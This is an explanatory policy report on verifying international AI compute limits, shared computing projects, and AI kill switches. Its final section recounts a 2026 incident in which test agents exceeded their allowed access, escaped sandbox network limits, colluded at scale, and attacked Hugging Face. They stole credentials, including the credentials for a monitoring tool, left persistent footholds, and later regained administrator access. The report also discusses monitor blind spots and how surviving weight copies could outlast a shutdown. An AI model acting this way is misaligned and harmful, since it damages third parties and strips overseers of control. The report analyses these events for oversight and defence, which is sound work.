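Independence is the weak assumption. Inspectors who draw serial numbers at random make sure that each draw tells them something new. But whatever hid a site from inspectors in spring will probably hide it in summer too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the inspectors' methods can't find the site at all, and a 50% chance that they can, in which case each round succeeds 40% of the time. The first round still has a 20% chance of success. After ten rounds, however, the probability is

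$$0.5\times(1-0.6^{10})\approx0.50$$

Repeating the same kind of inspection would never raise the chance of detection above 50%. Inspectors would do better to add a method that fails for different reasons, such as interviews alongside satellite images.

A training run could also reach the compute limit between inspections. A cluster of 1,000 chips takes 29 days to reach the MIRI cap. With one round of inspections every three months, there is about a one-in-three chance that a round takes place during the run, and that round would have a 20% chance of finding the site. Inspectors would therefore catch the run in progress only about 6% of the time.

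Violators can also choose where to cheat. If inspectors catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only half of those at hidden sites, a careful violator will use a hidden site. As Baker and colleagues point out, the whole system's chance of detecting a violation is then close to 50%, however good the checks are at declared sites.

### Which methods are ready

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. The table uses these ratings where they exist. The entry for network taps follows Baker and colleagues, and the one for interviews and whistleblowers follows Scher and Thiergart.

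| Method | What it reveals | What can stay secret | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Number and type of declared chips | Code, data, weights | Works now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Plans, hidden sites, false records | Anything outside the agreed questions | Usable within a year |
| Chip register | Owners and locations | All computation | Near-term |
| Signal-delay check | Rough location | Exact address, computation | Near-term in software; research needed for tamper-resistant versions |
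| Power and traffic measurements | Probable type of work | Code, data, weights | Works with cooperative operators; near-term for others |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared training took place | Weights and data, if the trusted cluster is secure | Research needed |
| Network taps | Mismatches with declared work | Most of the traffic, if both sides vet the device | Research needed |
| Operation counters in chips | Total computation | Code, data, weights | Research needed |

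Ansari's main finding is that a treaty would depend most on the methods that are least ready. Chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and it would take another four years for enough of those chips to come into use. Ansari thinks chip production could become too widespread to control by about 2032, or 2036 on an optimistic view. A programme begun in 2026 might finish just in time or slightly too late. These ratings are one researcher's reading of public work, and companies or governments may have made more progress in secret.

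Development has been slower than some hoped. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one type of secure monitoring processor in under two years. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had built the leading design or tested it against physical attack.

Scher and Thiergart are still fairly hopeful, because inspectors with more access need less technology. An inspector in a data centre can confirm that a machine is off without any new device. Both wrote for MIRI, which wants a treaty, but the point is sound. Two governments that badly wanted an agreement could start with inspectors and cameras. If they wanted to keep foreign inspectors out, they would have to wait for engineers to develop other ways to check compliance.

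### What carries over from nuclear arms control

Under the START treaties, the US and the Soviet Union (later Russia) told each other how many missiles they had and where. Some missiles carried unique identifying marks, and inspectors could visit a base at short notice to check it against its declaration. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Chip registers, serial numbers and surprise visits would work similarly. Nuclear rivals that were willing to disclose where their missile bases were could probably do the same for their data centres.

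AI inspectors could borrow other practices from the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency. It checks a nuclear plant's design during construction so that nobody can add a hidden room, and it uses cameras and seals that show whether anyone has tampered with them. Ansari argues that AI hardware should also show signs of tampering. A government with an excellent laboratory could probably break into a few chips, but it would struggle to alter thousands without leaving evidence.

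The IAEA also bases how often it inspects a material on how long it would take to turn that material into a weapon, which is about a month for separated plutonium. An AI agreement could similarly base inspections on how long a forbidden training run would take. A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the MIRI cap in three days, so permanent monitoring would have to replace occasional visits.

START inspectors mainly had to count missiles, because a missile's purpose is obvious. AI inspectors would have to work out what millions of identical chips were doing, often inside private companies whose code and weights are worth billions of dollars. Radiation detectors can help find smuggled nuclear material, but chips emit no signal that distinctive.

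The nuclear inspection system took decades to develop and still depends on national intelligence services. The IAEA has often learned of violations from governments rather than from its own inspectors. An AI agency would probably need the same help, and would have to judge whether intelligence services were telling the truth about rival countries.

### Penalties and rewards

Most warning signs will be ambiguous, so Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting an explanation, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the suspect cluster and partial penalties. As in nuclear inspections, the agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. It could also require cloud companies and governments to report breaches on their own territory, because failing to report one might show who was involved.

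For a penalty to deter cheating, its size $F$ multiplied by the chance of detection $d$ has to exceed the violator's gain $g$:

$$dF>g$$

To deter a violation, the penalty must be at least 1.1 times the gain if the chance of detection is 89%, and at least twice the gain if the chance is 50%. This formula doesn't help if the violator gains a decisive military advantage, because nobody may be able to impose a penalty afterwards. Supporters of a strict cap fear that outcome, so they need violations to be detected before the forbidden training run ends.

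Withholding chips is the most obvious penalty. It stops a country from adding computing power, but the chips it already has keep working, and the penalty is weaker against a country that makes its own. Trade and financial sanctions can reach beyond AI, though they also hurt the countries that impose them. The IAEA reports serious nuclear violations to the UN Security Council, but a similar process for AI would not work against the US or China because either could veto action. Between these two, the most credible penalty is probably that if one breaks the limit, the other will stop observing it too. That would restart the race the agreement was meant to prevent, but the threat gives both countries a reason to comply.

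Governments can also reward compliance. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to civilian nuclear technology, and an AI agreement could offer chips, computing time or the use of advanced models. Computing time may be the best of these for enforcement, because the supplier can stop providing it the same day, while chips are hard to recover once shipped.

### Threats of sabotage and war

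Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. The three argued that major powers already face this threat. They wanted governments to make it clearer so that nobody would start such a project.

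Deterrence through the threat of sabotage doesn't need a treaty or a trusted inspector, and it might restrain a government that would never sign an agreement. It could also strengthen a treaty, since a country that expected sabotage might prefer to let inspectors confirm that it had nothing to hide.

Sabotaging a rival's AI project could start a war. A government whose data centres had been bombed would be under great pressure to retaliate, and it might not limit its response to data centres. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage would have to come before the rival succeeded, based on uncertain intelligence about a project that was advancing gradually. Governments might disagree about when a project had become dangerous, and a false alarm could kill people. The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide their projects,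 spread them over many sites and keep copies of the model weights elsewhere, all of which make verification harder.

The proposal is most convincing if a rival's success would be nearly as bad as a war and an attack would delay the project long enough to matter. Anyone who doubts either condition has good reason to limit enforcement to penalties that governments can reverse. Baker and colleagues list cyber and physical attacks among the possible responses, but they would want any such threat to work so well that nobody ever carried it out.

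### States outside the agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend that members normally refuse to send AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Members would also have to stop outsiders from renting their computing power.

Countries essential to the chip supply chain would have to take part, or at least follow the same rules. A large power might insist on this. For example, the Match Act, another bill attached to the American defence package, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales and maintenance of advanced chipmaking equipment destined for China.

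A country with few chips and no chip industry poses little immediate danger, but it may see the agreement as a way for rich countries to keep AI for themselves. Ansari notes that several governments already complain about American dominance and "AI protectionism". Offering them computing time under inspection would give them a reason to join, whereas refusing them chips would confirm the complaint. Ansari also cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry, while very loose ones are easy to evade.

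A coalition could probably manage without most small countries, but not without the US or China, since either could supply chips to other countries that refused to join.

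## Shared international computing networks

If an AI agreement rewards its members with computing time, several countries could own or govern the computers together. People often call such plans a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva. According to the London think tank Chatham House, European states founded CERN in 1954 for research beyond the means of any one country.

The term "shared international computing network" covers three very different designs. One international project could have the sole right to build frontier AI. A joint laboratory could do research while private companies carried on as before. Or countries could keep their own computing sites and share time on them.

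| | Sole frontier project | Joint laboratory | Network of national sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member states, perhaps with private investors | Member states, the EU and companies | Host countries, often with a shared fund |
| Who hosts the chips | One secure site, or several in the founding countries | A central site and smaller hubs | Each country |
| Who decides on use | A board of governments | Governments set strategy, research directors choose projects | Hosts or a joint committee, by application |
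| Who holds the weights | The project | The laboratory, which may publish or license them | Whoever trained the model |
| What a departing member takes | Its people's knowledge, and any chips on its territory | Its people's knowledge | Its own machines |

### One project with the sole right to frontier work

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the strictest version. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train models above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Its researchers would start with models of about GPT-4's size and redesign them to be easier to understand and control. They would build a more capable model only after proving the current one safe. If they couldn't, they would wait for a scientific breakthrough.

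MAGIC would have no connection to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and promise not to join similar projects afterwards. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore. All countries could join the ban and share the benefits, but few countries would take part in the most sensitive research. MAGIC would vet its findings before sharing them with members, because a method that gets the same ability from a smaller model could also make the largest models more powerful.

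The proposal doesn't set cost shares or a rule for leaving, and it deliberately puts aside whether governments would agree to any of this.

In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) also wants MAGIC to set the compute limits for everyone else. Countries that joined would get technical expertise, and those that refused would face export controls on chips. This would give MAGIC a conflict of interest, because a low limit would protect both the public and its own monopoly, and outsiders would struggle to tell which of the two motivated its managers.

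A joint laboratory could have a narrower monopoly. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting licensed companies build higher-risk AI and reserving only "very high-risk" systems for the laboratory. Nobody, including the laboratory, could build systems that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed.

The most concrete plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Its author calls it a work in progress. The founding members would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI. Members could train models above $10^{27}$ FLOP only with the project's approval. China could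 join later.

Votes would be based on investment. The US would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that kept to the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

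This gives the US less restraint than it seems to. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If companies bought the entire 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the American portion of those would be

$$\frac{52}{77}\approx 67.5\%$$

That is more than two-thirds, so the six-founder rule would be the only check on the US. But the draft treaty text at the end of the proposal omits it.

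### Holding the weights together

Forethought would encrypt the model weights and divide them so that nobody could decrypt them without six of the nine founders. Cryptographers have a standard method for this kind of arrangement, called secret sharing. Let $s$ be the decryption key, written as a number. Someone picks five more numbers at random and forms the curve

$$f(x)=s+a_1x+a_2x^2+a_3x^3+a_4x^4+a_5x^5$$

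Each founder receives one point on the curve. Six points determine the curve, so any six founders can calculate $s$. When the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, five points fit every possible value of $s$ equally well, so five founders who pool their points learn nothing about the key.

The method protects weights in storage, but chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, and half of the project's chips would be in the US. A government that controlled the building might copy the weights from a running machine. Secure hardware could make this harder, but existing chips have a poor record against attackers with physical access. Forethought proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible".

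Sending complete weights to every member would be worse, because each copy would need equally good protection. Sastry and colleagues call secure transfer an extremely challenging problem. Members could instead send questions to a model kept in one place, though whoever ran it could cut them off.

The rule also matters when founders leave. If four of the nine left and refused to cooperate, the remaining five could not decrypt the project's weights. The founders could prevent this by issuing new key shares before the departure took effect, but at least six would have to cooperate. If the US left, half the chips would already be on its territory. Forethought's draft has no withdrawal clause and needs one specifying who keeps the machines, which would be much easier to negotiate before anyone wanted to leave.

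### A laboratory alongside private developers

A joint laboratory can operate without a ban on its competitors. Sastry and colleagues point out that it could train frontier models, work on medicine and clean energy, study AI safety, or provide computing power to any large research project.

*Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a European laboratory whose main purpose is to make general AI trustworthy. It would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The EU, member countries and companies would pay most of this, and the laboratory would earn some money by licensing technology and renting out spare computing capacity. The first members would be EU and neighbouring countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

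National representatives would sit on the board and set the strategy, with advice from two independent expert boards. The representatives would have little say over individual projects, since each government might otherwise favour its own industry. Sensitive work would take place at a central site, while other research could use smaller hubs around Europe. Partial members would pay less and have access only to less sensitive work.

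The laboratory would publish its weights at first. As models became more dangerous, it would license the weights to approved companies, and eventually it would keep the weights to itself and let customers use the models remotely.

Private developers could ignore such a laboratory's findings, so it would improve safety mainly by discovering methods that developers wanted to use or that regulators could require. It would not give governments control over anyone else's training runs.

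### Access in return for limits

Shared computing could still support an agreement if it were open only to countries that accepted inspections and training limits. At $2 per chip-hour, a year's use of 10,000 chips is worth about $175 million. That could matter a great deal to a small country's universities but very little to the US or China.

The supplier of shared computing would have to supervise its use, because 10,000 chips could reach a $10^{24}$ FLOP cap in three days. Hausenloy and colleagues mention an optional "compute bank", which would let outside researchers use chips remotely while staff monitored their work.

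Joint control can also let members see what the others are doing. Belfield proposes an American-led project with allies and companies. He expects Washington to consult its allies without giving them votes, but thinks it would have to keep most of them reasonably content because they could withdraw. The partners would need to know when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much compute it would use. They could pass some of this information to rivals, who would then have less reason to fear a surprise attack.

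Belfield also thinks allies have bargaining power because they control much of the chip supply chain and can offer researchers and cheap electricity. If the US excluded them, they could try to build their own project. He questions how credible this threat is, since the East Asian allies depend on the US for defence.

### More capacity and more to steal

Forethought accepts that the same project would make AGI arrive earlier. It wants governments to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that the project gets far enough ahead of its competitors to stop at dangerous moments without losing its lead. Speeding up AGI this way is worthwhile only if the members do stop, and a government that has just spent hundreds of billions of dollars to get ahead may not want to.

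Shared projects also spread skills. The Centre for Future Generations sees it as a benefit that visiting scientists would take new techniques home, but for a project like MAGIC this would be a leak.

The risk of theft is harder to assess. Belfield recalls Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who became perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. But several other spies were Americans, so keeping foreigners out would not have kept the secret. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. One heavily guarded site might therefore protect model weights better than five companies do now, although a thief or saboteur who got in would find everything in one place.

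### What public money buys

CERN's annual budget has been around 1.2 billion Swiss francs in recent years, or about $1.5 billion. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is more than thirty times as large.

Europe's main public scheme is the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a partnership that pools supercomputers (Bas and Acelas, 2024, *Compute for Good*). Some of its sites are "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with help for AI developers. In early 2025, the Centre for Future Generations put the maximum computing investment in one AI factory at €400 million, enough to buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units. At that price, about €80,000 per unit, 100,000 units would cost €8 billion, or about six years of CERN's budget.

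A GB200 has roughly the computing power of five H100s. The table's figures hold if each H100-equivalent runs at the useful speed from the earlier cost illustration and the whole machine works on one task. Isambard-AI is a British public supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 chips of the H100's generation.

| Machine | $10^{24}$ FLOP (MIRI's cap) | $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP (GPT-4) | $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP (largest known run) |
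|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5 days | 3.5 months | 7 years |
| AI factory with 5,000 GB200s | 28 hours | 23 days | 19 months |
| Cluster with 100,000 GB200s | 83 minutes | 28 hours | 29 days |

An AI factory at the spending limit could therefore train a model on the scale of GPT-4, but a model on the scale of today's frontier would be out of date by the time training finished. Training would take much longer in practice because many users share the machine. A project with a tenth of the machine would need almost eight months for a GPT-4-scale run.

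A network of such sites would still be useful for studying existing models, testing safety methods and training specialised systems. It could also run open-ended searches that need little compute and that a cap on training would miss.

The proposed European laboratory would be much larger. If it spent half of its €30–35 billion on GB200s at €80,000 each, it would have around 200,000 of them, with about as much computing power as Meta's AI laboratory used at the end of 2025. But its total spending would average €10–12 billion a year, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI is spending on compute in 2026, so it would probably start near the frontier and then fall behind.

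### Public programmes and proposals

EuroHPC is the largest programme that shares computing across borders. By October 2025, it had chosen 19 AI factories in 16 EU countries. If each had the maximum of 5,000 GB200s, together they would have just over a quarter of the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Researchers and companies can apply for time on machines in other countries. Britain also takes part, although it has left the EU.

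The European Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and in 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for them. At €80,000 per GB200, the chips for five sites would cost €40 billion, so the plan depends on private investors. In January 2026, EU governments changed EuroHPC's rules to let it support gigafactories. These plans don't satisfy supporters of a single research centre. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a viewpoint on the Science|Business news site, argues that Europe needs a "big science initiative" comparable to CERN.

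Most other public schemes serve one country. In January 2024 the American government began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time donated by agencies and companies. Britain opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in 2025. India's national AI programme subsidises the rental of tens of thousands of chips for local developers and researchers.

Proposals for wider sharing are much smaller or less definite. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity. That is about three weeks of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. The summit's declaration mentioned a voluntary charter for widening access to AI resources. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization also emphasises helping developing countries.

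These programmes and proposals are meant to widen access, and they don't require countries to give up frontier training in return. Existing law imposes some conditions, such as the EU's AI Act, which applies to a model trained at an AI factory when its developer puts it on the market, as it would to a model trained anywhere else. A network meant to enforce an international limit would need further conditions, starting with a declaration of the purpose of each large job.

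### What CERN, ITER and Intelsat suggest

CERN members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council, so a large country pays far more than a small one for the same voting power. Governments accept this partly because particle physics has little immediate commercial or military value and CERN publishes its results. A member can leave, as Spain did in 1969 before returning in 1983, without taking anything that the others need to keep secret.

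ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, shows that even rivals can share a large project. Its members are the EU, the US, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. The EU pays about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each, mostly by making components. Every member's industry gains some experience this way, but a late or faulty part from one country can delay everyone. When the members signed their agreement in 2006, they hoped to start the reactor in about ten years. A plan announced in 2024 puts the start of research in 2034.

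A delay like that would be fatal to an AI project because its chips would lose most of their value. If chips keep 72% of their value each year, they keep only 19% after five years. An AI laboratory could avoid many of ITER's engineering problems by buying standard chips, but not if seven governments first had to divide the contracts among their own companies.

ITER also survived the departure of the US, which left during the design stage in the late 1990s and rejoined in 2003. The remaining partners continued with a smaller and cheaper design. Fusion research was slow enough to allow this, but an AI project that lost its largest member for four years would probably never recover its position.

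Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, moved much faster. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), an American law began the process in 1962, an international agreement followed two years later, and the network reached global coverage five years after that. The United States negotiated with a small group of allies and postponed the hardest questions. Members invested in the system, paid to use it and received a return on their money.

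The US began with 60.1% of the votes, based on expected use, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members. For some decisions, including those on budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so European members could delay these decisions but not block them. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, the US accepted a maximum of 40%.

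Forethought takes this as evidence that a leading country will share control of valuable technology if it gets to make the early decisions. But control of the first AGI might give the US the power to refuse a later negotiation, which satellites didn't. Forethought's AI plan would postpone its permanent agreement until as late as five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first. By then, the other founders could have very little to bargain with. They would be wiser to insist on fixed limits to American control before the project began.

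### Whether rivals would pool their best technology

Intelsat also did not handle the most sensitive work, because armed forces kept separate satellite systems. Military and civilian uses of frontier AI are harder to separate because the same model may write software for a bank and find weaknesses in an enemy's network.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the politically realistic version of such a project is another laboratory trying to catch up, which would do little for safety. A version that paused private development and merged the leading companies would help, according to the post, but is unrealistic because the companies' chief executives have "way too much ego". The post proposes that governments first agree on which kinds of AI to forbid, then create an inspection agency. It cites calls for some form of international oversight by the heads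 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at the New Delhi summit. The argument assumes that safety depends more on enforcement than on further research. People who think nobody yet knows how to make powerful AI safe have a stronger reason to fund a laboratory.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that rivalry between major powers will limit what any global institution can do, and that overlapping bodies will form, some open to every country and others only to allies. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage is more favourable to pooling. He compares today's AI industry to a world in which one person puts up each building alone. But he isn't certain that a joint project is the right plan.

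The precedents mostly support the critics on sharing between the US and China. Rivals have shared research that was decades away from commercial use, and allies have shared a commercial system that one of them dominated, but in neither case did two competing powers hand over their most valuable technology. An American-led project with allies is more plausible, but it would exclude China and leave it racing against a stronger competitor.

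Renting out existing machines under supervision requires much less of governments. A group of countries could reserve part of its companies' clusters for members that accept inspection, without building a new frontier project or giving anyone the weights of its best models. The two largest powers would have little need for this access, so the arrangement could bring more countries into an agreement between those two but could not replace it.

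## How a kill switch works and where it fails

A supplier of computing time can stop supplying it, but that may not stop an AI system that has already spread beyond the supplier's machines. A company can turn off individual servers, but a powerful system runs on many of them, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The available measures range from cancelling one request to cutting the power to a whole site.

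### From one request to a whole site

The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a well-prepared organisation that has already decided to act.

| Measure | Who can take it | How fast | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a request or an agent | Whoever runs the agent | Seconds | One task, perhaps half finished |
| Revoke its credentials (passwords and access keys) | Whoever issued them | Minutes, if staff know which ones it has | Everyone else who uses the same credentials |
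| Block an account | Model provider or cloud company | Minutes | All of that customer's agents |
| Disable a capability, such as internet access | Whoever runs the agent, or the developer | Minutes to hours | Legitimate work that needs it |
| Roll back to an earlier model | Developer | Hours | Products that depend on the newer model's abilities |
| Withdraw a model | Developer and any cloud company that hosts it | Hours | Every product built on the model |
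| Halt a training run | Developer or cluster owner | Minutes | Work since the last save |
| Cut power to a cluster | Site owner or power company | Minutes | Everything on the site, including other customers' work |

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that can halt a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios. Staff can use the narrower measures on a weak suspicion because they disrupt little. But a company that runs agents on somebody else's model can stop only its own agents, as *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) points out. Many companies can't reliably do even that. A survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in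 real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

Rolling back to an earlier model only helps if that model is safer, and it doesn't undo anything the newer one has done. For an open-ended system, someone also has to work out which version first went wrong, then discard all the versions developed from it.

Halting a training run is fairly cheap because developers regularly save the weights. A run on 100,000 chips that saves every hour loses at most 100,000 chip-hours, or $200,000 at $2 each. The saved weights remain after a shutdown, even if the power is cut, so somebody has to secure them. If a power company disconnects a large site, it may only cause the backup generators to start.

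### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack software by running them as agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

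The incident report from OpenAI gives most of these times, which are in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get around the limits on their internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the hacking tests, but they decide not to stop them |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
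| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain secrets from Hugging Face's production systems |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands there |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI gets an alert about agents' activity inside its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
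| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack |

Hugging Face couldn't switch off the agents, so it had to shut them out. It closed the vulnerabilities, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but staff didn't connect them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The last recovered action came after Hugging Face cut network access. Many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. OpenAI didn't begin its own shutdown until six days after the last recovered action.

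That shutdown took ten days. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, blocked the hacking test and cut off most network access. By 23 July, it had shut down all known work with the main model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July, it stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more saved version, which it had missed earlier.

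### How much an agent can do before it stops

The number of actions an agent takes before somebody stops it is

$$N=\lambda\,(t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{confirm}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{act}})$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of actions per hour and the times are in hours. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly 108 hours, or 163 an hour. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze. That is 320 an hour.

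OpenAI has since changed its alert process, which it described to members of Congress in a letter dated 31 August. Automated alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring software picks up the activity. Goryachev notes that the company hasn't published how long the pause itself takes, so the example assumes ten minutes:

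| Stage | Time | Actions at 320 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and notify staff | 30 minutes | 160 |
| Confirm | 30 minutes | 160 |
| Decide | None, because pausing is the default | 0 |
| Act | 10 minutes | 53 |
| Total | 70 minutes | 373 |

The total would be higher if the monitor took a while to notice anything.

Some of those actions matter far more than others. On 11 July, the agents posted working credentials on their shared message board 26 minutes after first obtaining Hugging Face's secrets, so they could have done it within the 30 minutes allowed for confirming an alert. After that, stopping the agent that found the credentials would not have been enough, because other agents had them too. The agents needed nearly 13 hours from running the first command to gain control across several Hugging Face clusters, so a 70-minute response could have prevented most of that.

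On 19 July, OpenAI stopped the first tests five and a half hours after the alert. At 320 actions an hour, that is enough time for nearly 1,800 actions. During the delay, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, even a response as slow as the one on 19 July would have been in time. But OpenAI made this judgement after it knew what the attack looked like. Anthropic's tests of its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, were less encouraging. The monitor had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight attacks every time and missed half of the 40 every time, according to Axios.

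Outsiders can't fully check OpenAI's account. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained that OpenAI had refused to release its logs. The company also hadn't told him how often its models had reached the internet without permission, or whether staff had disconnected monitoring during earlier tests.

On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking tests and decided that they didn't need to stop them. A faster switch would not have changed that decision. The new rule might have, because it requires a pause unless staff can show that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on ending tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. It told Congress in a letter that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

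### Systems that stop by default

A dead-man's switch halts a machine unless someone keeps giving it permission to run. On some trains, it applies the brakes if the driver lets go of a handle. An AI system with such a switch would receive permission to run for a fixed period and stop if that permission wasn't renewed. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) proposes that the US require off-switches on all advanced AI systems and dead-man's switches on the most capable and autonomous ones.

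The permission period determines how quickly the system stops. If permission lasts an hour and the controllers decide at a random moment not to renew it, the system runs for another half hour on average. A shorter period stops it sooner but makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If one renewal in 10,000 fails by accident, hourly renewals cause about one unwanted stop a year, while renewals every minute cause about 53. Stopping the system only after several missed renewals in a row would prevent most of these, but not those caused by a long network failure.

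A dead-man's switch works even if the controllers can't reach the system, but it doesn't help if they don't know anything is wrong. OpenAI's staff would probably have renewed permission on 27 June, since they saw the alert and let the test continue. Making renewal depend on a fresh inspection would be safer, but somebody would have to do one every time.

Chips could have a similar switch. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Washington think tank CNAS proposed that advanced AI chips should need a valid licence to run. In one version, a licensing authority would use a secret key to sign a digital licence for each chip. A security module on the chip would check the signature and expiry date, and the chip would stop when the licence ran out. Van Beek wants the US government to require such licences for large clusters that run the most sensitive models. The chips would also shut down if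 they detected that they were outside an approved area.

Chip licences could also stop stolen and published models, because every copy needs chips to run. But this would work only if the copy was on licensed chips and the authority knew which ones. If the authority didn't know, it would have to stop many innocent users' chips as well.

Only parts of these designs exist today. Companies can already stop agents, revoke credentials and withdraw models, but OpenAI's automatic shutdown is still in development. Versions of the chip technology exist, but CNAS says they need better protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, according to Axios. Ansari's timetable for secure on-chip mechanisms suggests that a licensing system could take most of a decade. Any country that could make or buy chips without these mechanisms could avoid the licensing system.

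### What keeps running after a shutdown

Central clusters make agents easier to stop because one owner can cut off thousands of them at once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed OpenAI's chips to run the models that chose their actions, so OpenAI could have stopped them on 11 July if it had known what they were doing.

The agents also controlled a program on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base for the attack. They stored stolen data in an outside account and installed software on Hugging Face's machines to check for new instructions every five seconds. If OpenAI had cut the power to its cluster, that software would have kept checking, but the agents could no longer have sent it instructions.

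Somebody else could have used what was left. Something similar happened inside OpenAI on 19 July, when agents running a different model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity. They used them to regain administrator access without having to repeat the original break-in. An open-ended system that ran for months could leave behind far more tools, accounts and stored knowledge, which a successor could use to continue its work.

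An agent could also keep going if it had a paid account with another model provider or a copy of its own weights on rented chips. OpenAI did not report that the July agents had taken any weights. If they had, each copy would have needed only a server with a few chips. Suppose investigators have a 95% chance of finding any one copy, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all of 20 copies is

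$$0.95^{20}\approx36\%$$

A single remaining copy is enough to make more.

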